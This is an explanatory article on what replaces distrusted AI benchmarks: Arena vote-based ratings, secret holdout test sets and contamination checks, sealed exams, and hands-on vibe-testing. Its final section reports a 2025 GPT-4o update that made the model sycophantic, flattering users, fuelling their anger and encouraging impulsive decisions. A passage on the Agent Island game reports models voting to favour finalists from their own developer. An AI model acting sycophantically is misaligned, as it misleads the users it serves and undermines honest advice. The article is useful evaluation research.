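# What replaces AI capability benchmarks when their scores are no longer trusted

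## The case for ranking models by users' votes

Developers and researchers usually compare AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many people no longer trust the scores, because test questions leak into training data, the best models score almost the same, and developers choose which results to publish. They now also rely on substitutes: users' votes, secret test questions, hands-on judgement, the reputation of evaluators, and composite indices, which combine results from many benchmarks into one number.

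An arena ranking uses people's votes instead of an answer key. Two AI models answer the same request, and a person picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. A statistical model then turns many such votes into a rating for each AI model. Chatbot Arena, a free public website, made the method famous. LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, began collecting votes there in April 2023 and published the first leaderboard that May. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

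*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, reports that the site had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models by January 2024. On 22 November 2026, Arena's main text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Other boards cover web search, images, documents, web development, and making and editing pictures and video. The newest boards rank agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. These boards use not only votes but also signals such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

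### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor to Arena can type any prompt. The site draws two models, shows their answers side by side without names, and lets the visitor keep talking to both until one looks better. The visitor can then vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, and under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast with the names showing does not count.

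LMArena deliberately shows the best and newest models more often, partly because visitors want them and partly because a new model's rating settles sooner that way. Since July 2025 it has limited how many copies of the most repeated prompts it counts, which removes about 10% of votes, and has dropped conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which removes under 4% more.

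### From votes to ratings

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for experiments that compare things in pairs. Each model gets one number, its rating R, and the gap between two ratings fixes the chance that a voter prefers one model to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The base 10 and the 400 come from Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, and only set the size of a point. Chiang and colleagues write the same model with e instead of 10 and without the 400, so one unit on their scale is about 174 points. If A leads B by 70 points, 10^(−70/400) is about 0.67, and 1/1.67 gives A roughly 60% of the votes. If A leads by 20 points, 10^(−20/400) is about 0.89, and A gets about 53%.

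Leads at the top are even smaller. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's November text leaderboard with a score of 1,527, seven points above the next model, which gives it an expected 51 votes in 100 against that model. The models ranked fourth to fifteenth were within 20 points of one another. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points below the leader, should win about 22 votes in 100 against it.

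Arena's software uses logistic regression to find the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It uses all the votes together, whereas standard Elo adjusts two ratings after each game, which makes Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Two models that were never matched still get comparable ratings through the opponents they share. The software gives each battle less weight when its two models are matched often, so that uneven matching does not skew the ratings.

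Ranking models by votes assumes that one rating per model is enough to predict how people will vote between any two. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as could happen when each model is good at something different, no set of ratings can reproduce the votes. Chiang and colleagues chose margins of error that stay valid when the formula for predicting votes from ratings is only an approximation. Even so, a forecast that one model will win 60% of votes against another can still be wrong.

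### Why close ranks may be ties

A model's rating is an estimate from a sample of votes. Other visitors with other prompts would have produced a slightly different rating, and the 95% confidence interval shows how much it could plausibly have differed. Arena used to compute this interval by resampling the votes at random many times and refitting the ratings each time. In July 2025, it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

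The top model in the software and IT category of Arena's November text board leads by one point, and a lead that small takes many votes to confirm. If two models are about equal, n direct votes between them measure the gap to within roughly 680/√n points at 95% confidence. That margin is about 22 points after a thousand votes, seven points after 9,500, and one point after 460,000. Fewer direct votes can be enough, because votes on each model against shared opponents also narrow the margin.

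Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed a cautious rule for ranks. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public release of the ranking code, includes ratings computed from a sample of votes, and applying the rule to them gives this:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124.1 | 1,117.6 to 1,130.5 | 1 |
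| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 1,097.9 | 1,082.0 to 1,113.8 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093.3 | 1,078.4 to 1,108.3 | 2 |
| o3 | 1,079.4 | 1,072.9 to 1,085.9 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March version) | 1,078.1 | 1,071.3 to 1,084.9 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | 1,074.8 | 1,064.6 to 1,085.1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 1,074.5 | 1,067.2 to 1,081.8 | 3 |

Five models share second place, though their ratings span 23 points. The next model's interval misses the tie by a fifth of a point, even though its rating is almost the same as that of the model above it. Strictly, the ranking rule requires wider intervals because it compares many models at once, and wider intervals would produce more ties. A shared rank means only that the models cannot yet be ordered from the votes, and is weak evidence that they are equally good.

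The same model was once submitted twice and scored 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. A 15-point lead that looks like progress between two different models could therefore also be due to chance.

### Taking style out of the vote

By 2024 some ratings looked odd to people who used the models. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. The operators suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with many headings and bullet points. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they changed the regression to estimate the effect of style separately.

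The new version adds four terms to the rating gap, for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each difference is proportional. For length, it is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore has little effect between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, where the ratio is 0.02, but a much larger one between answers of 40 and 20, where it is 0.33. The team puts the four differences on a common scale, and the fit gives each one a coefficient, just as it gives each model a rating. A model's rating then estimates its strength against an opponent whose answer has the same length and formatting.

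Length had by far the largest effect of the style features, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Under the formula, one extra unit of length on the common scale raises a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%. Controlling for style left the top model in first place, but GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

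LMSYS acknowledged that style control has a weakness because nobody assigned the lengths of responses at random. A worked-out solution to a reasoning problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, and the regression can attribute some of that quality to length. Style control may therefore penalise models for being thorough. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which would settle whether it does.

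The method spread anyway. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival voting site that uses it. Arena's text board showed the style-controlled ranking by default in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena returned its search board to plain Bradley-Terry in August 2025 after noticing that style affects votes differently there. It also began turning some ordinary chats into battles, in which voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May 2026 it applied the style-control method to both biases.

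### The argument for the crowd

Operators first argue that voting avoids contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The questions in a fixed test eventually leak, but a model can't memorise questions that users haven't written yet. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* checked this on 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, using software to measure similarity in meaning. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days, and under 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. However, when a well-known model comes out, many visitors ask it the same trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", and developers can prepare for those. The results are still strong evidence against plain memorisation, but they are no evidence against tuning a model to voters' general taste or selecting the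 best of many private entries. Critics such as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) focus on these practices in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

A fixed test saturates when the best models all score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. Arena ratings have no maximum, because they record only how often a model beats the others. A better model can always take votes from the current leader, as long as the prompts reveal the difference. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but 58% on planning trips and 53% on recommending films. If most visitors ask for things that every good model does well, ratings bunch together, and the crowded top of the November board fits this pattern. In response, Arena also ranks models on harder subsets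 of prompts. Its Expert board, launched in November 2025, uses only the most demanding 5.5%.

Arena's users also write the prompts themselves. Benchmark authors tend to choose questions with answers that a program can check, but much of what people want from a chatbot has no such answer. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. The prompts come from real users, but only those of one website. The researchers conceded that these users were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that prompts typed into a chat page may not resemble the work that businesses give to models.

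The last argument for voting is almost political, in that no panel decides what a good answer is. Arena wants evaluation to reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion", and its *$100M in eight months* compares voting on models to democracy. Amateurs may judge badly, so Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge a sample of battles again, without seeing the models' names and using a search engine to check facts. The crowd agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Most of the shortfall came from voters who missed factual errors. The crowd also gave GPT-4 Turbo only 81% of its battles against Llama 2 13B, while the experts gave it 87% to 89%. The crowd got the order right, but on pairs that were not close. Today's leading models are closer and harder to rank, and what voters reward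 when both answers look competent is a separate question.

Arena asks users to compare models instead of grading them because thousands of strangers will never agree on how to grade. Comparisons also appear to hold up when users become harder to please, an advantage Arena's designers could only partly foresee. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. In all fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from the start. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. If Arena had asked users to score models out of ten, an unchanged model would have appeared to get worse.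 This is probably the best independent support for the method, and even Singh and colleagues accept that large-scale evaluation by users can give a valuable signal if done right.

### The same idea with another judge

Models can also be ranked head-to-head without human voters. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) has them play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven anonymous players talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds, and then the eliminated players choose the winner from the remaining two. The ratings come from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two contestants by defining a player's chance of winning as its skill divided by the sum of all the players' skills. Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, against 3.10 for GPT-5.2. With these ratings, GPT-5.5 should beat GPT-5.2 about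 64% of the time in a two-player contest, which is equal to a lead of roughly 100 Elo points.

The game keeps two of the arena's advantages, since opponents adapt and there is no maximum score. But it loses the real users and their tasks, and it rewards persuasion and alliance-building among models. The models acting as judges also favor finalists from their own developer. In the final vote, they were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back such a finalist than other models were, and for OpenAI's models the difference was 15.7 points. Murphy points out that this undermines the scoring, which assumes that a player's skill does not depend on who the other players are.

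## The case for secret test questions

A private holdout is a set of test questions that an evaluator keeps secret from developers and the public. Like an arena, it tests models on questions that should not have been in their training data. It also has an answer key, so it can test work that a casual visitor to an arena could not judge, such as a repair to a large program.

Developers train their models on text from the open web, so a test question that appears there may end up in the training data together with its answer. Keeping the question secret prevents this, because a model can't have memorised a question that nobody outside the evaluator has seen. The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, wrote that if a benchmark is never released, "contamination becomes impossible by design".

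Secrecy keeps a model from memorising the test questions, but it does not stop a developer from training the model on thousands of similar ones. The protection also ends once the questions get out, and to test a commercial model an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's own servers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) would count a test as leaked from that moment, which would limit a secret test of commercial models to one use. The paper comes from Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs machine-learning contests. Most evaluators accept the risk of a leak and try to limit it.

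### How evaluators keep questions secret

The simplest method is to publish none of the questions. Scale AI did this in May 2024 with its SEAL leaderboards, which at first covered coding, maths, instruction following and multilingual ability. Experts wrote the questions from scratch. Scale, which also sells training data to AI developers, assumed that a developer might log the questions during a test. So by default, a model counts only if its developer has never had a model tested on those questions before, according to Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024). Scale can make exceptions for major launches, but it greys out those entries and notes the risk. The rule uses up questions quickly, since a developer releasing five models a year would need five fresh sets. Scale planned to refresh the leaderboards several times a year.

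Other evaluators publish some questions and hide a matching set. ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, works this way. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 public evaluation tasks and two hidden sets of 120 each, according to eWeek.

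The ARC Prize Foundation uses one of its two hidden sets to test commercial models over the internet. Their developers must agree to keep no data, but *ARC Prize Verified* says some tasks may still leak over time and therefore calls the set "semi-private". The other set is for a prize contest, and only a few trusted people can see it. Under the rules in *ARC Prize 2025*, entrants saw their standing on the semi-private set during the contest, but the fully private set decided the winners. Entrants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores. The foundation also releases a new version of ARC-AGI roughly every year.

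Contest hosts such as Kaggle can run entries on machines with no network connection, so the questions never leave the host's machines. This is the best secrecy available, but the developer has to hand over the model itself. Companies that sell access to their models rarely do that, so the questions used to test the most widely used models are usually less well protected.

LiveBench regularly replaces its questions with new ones drawn from recent maths competitions, research papers, news articles and film synopses. A program marks the answers against a key. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* describes the updates as monthly, while Sculley and colleagues describe them as weekly. The newest questions stay private, and the operators can release older ones for outsiders to check.

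Regularly replacing test questions works only if the replacements are newer than the model's training data, and much of the source material is already on the web. *LiveBench* (White, 2024) first described its benchmark as "contamination-free" and "immune", but the later version of the paper describes it as "contamination-limited" and "resistant". Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model scores 60% in spring and another scores 65% in autumn, the autumn questions may have been easier, so the operators need to rerun old models on each new set.

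A contest can even use questions whose answers do not exist yet, so that nobody can leak them. The Konwinski Prize freezes the competing models for three months and then tests them on software problems that programmers reported in the meantime. In another contest, CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined them, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. The drawback is that a developer may have replaced its model by the time the score arrives.

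### What a hidden twin can measure

With a hidden twin, an evaluator can also estimate how much contamination has inflated the public score. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that has seen neither should do about equally well on both, and a model that has memorised public answers should do better on the public set. Some gap will appear by chance, so the evaluator divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap:

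z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of public and hidden questions that the model gets right, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions.

Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 public questions right and 74% of 500 private ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.00032 + 0.00038), or about 2.7 points, so the six-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 40. With 100 questions in each set, the standard error rises to 5.9 points and the same gap is only about one standard error. Chance would produce it nearly one time in three, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. For a three-point gap to reach two standard errors, each set would need about 1,500 questions.

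ARC-AGI-2's sets are much smaller than that. The foundation accepts an outside team's score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. For a model that solves half the tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 6.5 points with 120 tasks in each set. An uncontaminated entry would then exceed the three-point limit nearly two times in three. The foundation matches the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce the noise, but the limit still looks too tight for sets of this size.

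A gap can also appear because one set is harder, which makes gaps difficult to interpret. In the first version of ARC-AGI, the public tasks were easier than the semi-private ones, so the ARC Prize Foundation allows a gap of ten points. The foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that Claude 3.5 scored 21% on the public tasks and 14% on the semi-private ones, and GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%. The program that won the 2020 contest fell from 39% to 17%, while an entry by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt went from 42% to 43%. Difficulty could explain the two models' modest drops, but it doesn't explain the 2020 program's 22-point drop well, because Greenblatt's entry faced the same tasks and scored about the same on both sets. The program's author had probably tuned it to the public tasks, which a secret test set can reveal along with memorised answers.

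The best way to get two equally hard sets is to write all the questions together and publish a random half. Half of the questions are public in FACTS Grounding, a test of whether models stick to a document they are given. The comparison works only while the other half stays secret. If both halves leak, the gap between a model's scores on them closes and the leak goes undetected. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of leakage, although a gap can also narrow because newer models are better at unfamiliar tasks.

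### An early test with 1,205 new problems

Older machine-learning benchmarks gave less reason to worry about reusing a test. When researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, a benchmark the field had used for years, models ranked in nearly the same order as on the old images. But those models had learned from a separate set of training images, while a chatbot learns from a large part of the web, which may include the test.

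Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked whether this had happened with GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, had people write 2,108 problems without help from language models for GSM1k, a secret set designed to resemble GSM8k. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. After a further audit, and after removing problems so that the answers were similar in size to those in GSM8k, they had 1,205.

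Because the new test came three years after GSM8k, the team had to show that it was no harder. They gave people five problems, four old and one new, and paid them to spot the new one. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both tests. This check may be the most useful, because those models could not have seen either test.

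Some newer models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. That gap is about the same as in the worked example above, but here it was 3.5 standard errors because each set had over 1,200 problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do real arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

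Zhang and colleagues then tested whether memorisation explained the gaps. They measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k problems, which tends to be higher for text in the model's training data. Models with larger gaps tended to assign the text a higher probability, but the correlation was far from perfect. One of the models with the largest gaps did not assign it an especially high probability. That model may have picked up knowledge of the solutions indirectly, through another model that graded its reasoning during training. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their documented training data but showed almost no gap. A hidden twin therefore measures how far a public score overstates a model's ability on similar questions, and contamination is only one possible cause.

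The results for the leading models also weaken the case for secrecy somewhat. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a clear gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. The researchers think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. That may be true of school arithmetic, but it gives less reason to trust scores on tests where the best models still do poorly.

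Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to commercial developers' servers too, so they kept back a few extra problems in case it leaked. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it.

### A newer case from software

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* tests whether models can fix bugs and add features in real programs. It has 731 public tasks and 276 private ones from the unpublished code of 18 startups. When Scale first tested GPT-5, the model completed 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, a gap of about 3.1 standard errors. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, a gap of about 1.8 standard errors.

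GPT-5's gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence of contamination because the private tasks come from different kinds of programs than the main set, and Scale describes them as harder. A third set of 858 tasks would make a better comparison because it comes from public programs much like those in the main set, but Scale reserves it for internal use and does not publish results on it.

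Comparing several models helps show whether difficulty explains a drop, because a harder private set should lower all their scores. In September 2026, Morph, which sells AI coding tools, listed Scale's public and private results side by side. GPT-5.4 fell from 59.1% to 43.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 51.9% to 47.1%. GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points more, or roughly two standard errors, which suggests that something besides difficulty contributed to the drops. However, these two models had the largest and smallest drops of the four that Scale tested with the same software on both sets, and comparing the extremes makes a difference look more significant than it is.

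Scores depend heavily on the software and settings used to run the test. Scale Labs now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks, up from 23.1%, but its private score in Morph's table is still 14.9%. Nearly 19 points of that 27-point gap come from a change in how Scale ran the public test, since the model and the tasks are the same.

### A sealed exam

Outsiders cannot check a hidden test for wrong answers or badly worded questions, and expert authors make these mistakes too. To get around this, Cruz and Aji proposed in *LLM Olympiad* (March 2026) keeping the questions secret until the models have answered them, then publishing everything. They took the idea from school competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad.

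The organisers would begin with a public call for difficult tasks. A small committee would choose among the proposals, check them for overlap with existing material, and freeze the collection on a set date. It would then encrypt the collection and publish a hash of the encrypted file. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a small change to the file gives a different string. Anyone could later use the hash to confirm that the organisers had not swapped tasks after seeing the results. The hash would not show who had read the tasks beforehand, so that part of the secrecy would still depend on trust.

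Developers would also have to commit to one version of their model before seeing any tasks. The organisers would run every model with the same software and the same limits on time and length. If they found a scoring bug, they would have to disclose it and retest every model. They would publish the scores first, then the tasks and scoring code within two to four weeks.

Cruz and Aji propose dividing the work so that no single group controls the whole exam. A steering committee would set the rules, a task committee would choose and seal the tasks, operators would run the models, and a fourth team would write the report. People who contribute tasks normally could not enter a model in the same round.

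The most useful new element is probably that developers would not even know the type of task in advance. The format of ARC-AGI puzzles is public, so a developer can have its model practise on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing the hidden set. Such practice is much harder if the exam could contain anything from extracting facts to following an argument.

Nobody had run such an exam when Cruz and Aji wrote, and they acknowledge its weaknesses. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, the organisers cannot be sure that the same model answers every question. They could repeat a few questions to catch changes, but they would still report these results separately as less certain. The pilot would have only five to ten tasks, with 100 to 500 questions each, so the ranking could depend on which tasks the committee chose. On a single task with 100 questions, two models that get about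 half of them right would need to be roughly 14 points apart for the organisers to rank them with confidence. The organisers would also need new tasks for each exam, because they publish the tasks afterwards.

### What to hide and what to publish

The choice between secrecy and openness does not have to cover the whole benchmark. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, separate a benchmark's content from its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the rules that turn answers into a score. The design is the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, together with the evidence that it does measure it. They place benchmarks on a map with one axis for each, and rate four of them as follows:

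| Benchmark | Secrecy of content | Openness of design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford | Low | High |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test, from the US standards institute NIST | Medium to high | Moderate |
| SEAL, from Scale AI | High | Low to moderate |

HELM publishes its questions, the models' answers and the scoring code, so anyone can check its results and any developer can train on its questions. Chatbot Arena counts as fairly secret because its users keep writing new prompts. Truong and colleagues favour benchmarks with private content and a public design, but they think none of their examples fully qualifies.

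The closest model for secret test questions is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can therefore judge the test's quality without seeing upcoming questions. AI evaluators need stricter secrecy than the College Board because a developer's server can record every word of a test, far more than a student can remember.

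The argument for keeping test content private comes partly from economics. In one model that Truong and colleagues cite, an employer does not tell a worker which of several measures will count most towards a reward, so the worker has to put effort into all of them. Similarly, a developer that does not know what a test will contain has more reason to improve its AI model generally. The result assumes, among other things, that the worker dislikes risk, and the researchers acknowledge that openness works better in other economic models.

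The argument for making a secret test's design public is that outsiders need reasons to trust the test. If a company says that its test measures reasoning, they need to know what it means by reasoning and why they should believe the scores. They also need some protection against an evaluator that shapes the test to suit its clients. Truong and colleagues are less clear about whether scoring rules should be public. They include them in the content that evaluators should hide, but later list scoring methods among the things to publish. Publishing the scoring rules seems better in most cases, because a secret rule would let an evaluator change the ranking without anyone noticing.

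ARC-AGI is not on their map but would be close to the corner they recommend. The foundation behind it keeps its test tasks secret but publishes its testing code, rules, donors and data on how well people do on the tasks. Three outside academics review its methods, but not each result.

Truong and colleagues also consider two rival positions. Some researchers would publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions, because they think any hidden part favors whoever has access to it. Others would hide nearly everything, because they think a result nobody can reproduce is still better than one that measures memory.

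## The case for hands-on judgement and reputation

Even a secret test consists of questions that somebody else chose. Someone who wants to know which model is best for their own work can try several models on some of it and compare the results. This informal method is called vibe-testing. People who can't do it, or don't have the time, usually rely on someone who has done it.

### How people try out a model

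*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. The most common method, which 74% used, was to try tasks from their own work, and 65% compared answers from different models. About half checked tone or style, 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handled them, and 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed. When judging answers, 92% cared about correctness, 59% about clarity and 41% about fit with their own way of working.

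Among those who answered the question, 86% had come across a model that felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. Still, when asked to rate how closely their impressions matched published results on a scale from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6 and nobody chose 1. The survey is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the volunteers came from sites such as X and Reddit and 94% were AI experts or had a technical background. The researchers also used a broad definition of vibe-testing that included doing it unconsciously.

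Journalists also publish hands-on tests of AI models. In *I just gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same job interview*, Tom's Guide had the three chatbots write a cover letter and answer the same interview questions, and named a winner for each round.

Other testers prefer odd requests. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, asks every image and video model for an otter on a plane. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing, he also describes asking each model ten times to rate a guacamole drone-delivery company out of ten. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but some models rated the idea three or four points higher than others. Standard benchmarks don't cover this difference, which would matter to a company that takes business advice from a model.

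People who build products on top of AI models work similarly. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 of them for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", and one called these "irreplaceable". Some used leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but nobody ran the big standard benchmarks on their product, and one called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

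Vibe checks can become fairly systematic. One interviewee, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompt for different characters, read the answers aloud and marked them out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. Another kept a list of what made answers good or bad and gave it to an AI judge as criteria, but still made the final decision themselves.

### When a favourite prompt becomes famous

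In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison asked 16 models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, which is an image written as code. Willison (2024) explained in *Pelicans on a bicycle* that he likes pelicans and doubted that the training data already contained such a drawing. He later tried the prompt on nearly every major new model. He meant the test as a joke, but the more useful models mostly drew better pelicans.

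The joke became famous. In February 2026, Jeff Dean of Google promoted a new model with a video that included an animated pelican on a bicycle, which Willison (2026) noted with approval in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. OpenAI released GPT Astra that September, and within an hour a social media feed described in *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* (Mehta, 2026) had filled with the same five demonstrations, including the pelican and a copy of Minecraft made with one prompt.

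A prompt this well known is an informal benchmark. Everyone uses the same task, although they still score it by whether the drawing looks good. The prompt has also lost the advantage Willison chose it for, because developers know about it and hundreds of examples are online.

In April 2026, Willison judged that a small Alibaba model running on his laptop had drawn a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. But in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) very much doubted that the small model was more useful. He briefly suspected that Alibaba had trained for the test, so he tried a prompt he had kept secret, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Alibaba's drawing. His backup prompts are in effect a private holdout, and he uses one up each time he publishes the result.

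Most vibe-testers are less exposed to this problem. Only 18% of the volunteers in the survey by Itzhak and colleagues had one prompt they always used, and 51% improvised. Improvised prompts, like LiveBench's changing questions, are hard to train for, but they make it difficult to compare this year's model with last year's. Mollick advises keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do and retrying them on each new model, advice that Willison reposted in 2024.

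### Turning personal taste into a procedure

Vibe-tests are hard to repeat or compare because each tester does something different. Itzhak and colleagues looked for common patterns in their survey and in 40 public comparisons of models (20 YouTube reviews, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles). They used two AI models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to find passages where someone tried a model on a specific task and gave a subjective verdict. They then checked the passages by hand.

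The researchers concluded that users personalise both their prompts and the criteria they use to judge the answers. They list seven ways prompts vary, including the type of task, the real-world setting, the strictness of the constraints and how much the user leaves unsaid. They also list eleven criteria, including correctness, clarity, how tiring an answer is to read, how hard the model is to steer and how human it seems.

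They then automated the process for programming problems. It starts with a short description of a user, such as a statistics student who knows little Python. An AI model expands the description into a profile and rewrites standard benchmark problems as that user might ask them. Two models answer each problem, and if only one answers correctly, that model wins. Otherwise, AI judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, weighted according to the profile.

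The team invented four users and compared four pairs of models on 100 problems from each of two benchmarks. On one of these, MBPP+, the first-named model won the following shares of comparisons with the original prompts and then with the personal ones:

| Models compared | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 3% → 77% | 1% → 55% | 8% → 43% | 91% → 58% |
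| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 9% → 94% | 16% → 77% | 63% → 97% | 88% → 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B | 48% → 93% | 53% → 90% | 48% → 97% | 66% → 70% |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 54% → 54% | 62% → 67% | 53% → 62% | 38% → 54% |

The preferred model changed in several cases. The biggest changes involved GPT-5.1, which tends to answer briefly, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B explains things like a tutor. An original problem asks only for a working function, so GPT-5.1 gives little else, and a judge looking for what a beginner needs prefers GPT-OSS-20B. The beginner's version of one problem also asks for plain explanations, a recap and small experiments, and GPT-5.1 did much better on prompts like these. Rewording the problems without personalising them had little effect, and left GPT-5.1 at 6% with the beginner.

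Standard prompts can therefore produce a misleading ranking for someone who would never ask that way. However, the personal prompts changed the length, context and constraints at once, so the results don't show which change mattered. The judges were also AI models. Six graduate students checked a sample of their verdicts and agreed with them 89% of the time on the original prompts. On the personal prompts, where the answers were longer, the students matched the AI judges on only 35% of the verdicts on individual qualities such as clarity and style. They matched one another on 28%, which is no better than chance. Real beginners might not switch models as readily as the simulated one did.

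### Failures that users noticed and tests missed

The best argument for hands-on judgement is that a test can only find the faults its designers thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic: it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, began withdrawing it three days later and admitted that launching had been "the wrong call".

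OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it had contributed to the problem by training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The expert testers were the only people in the process who sensed that something was wrong, but they hadn't identified the fault, and some were more worried about tone and style.

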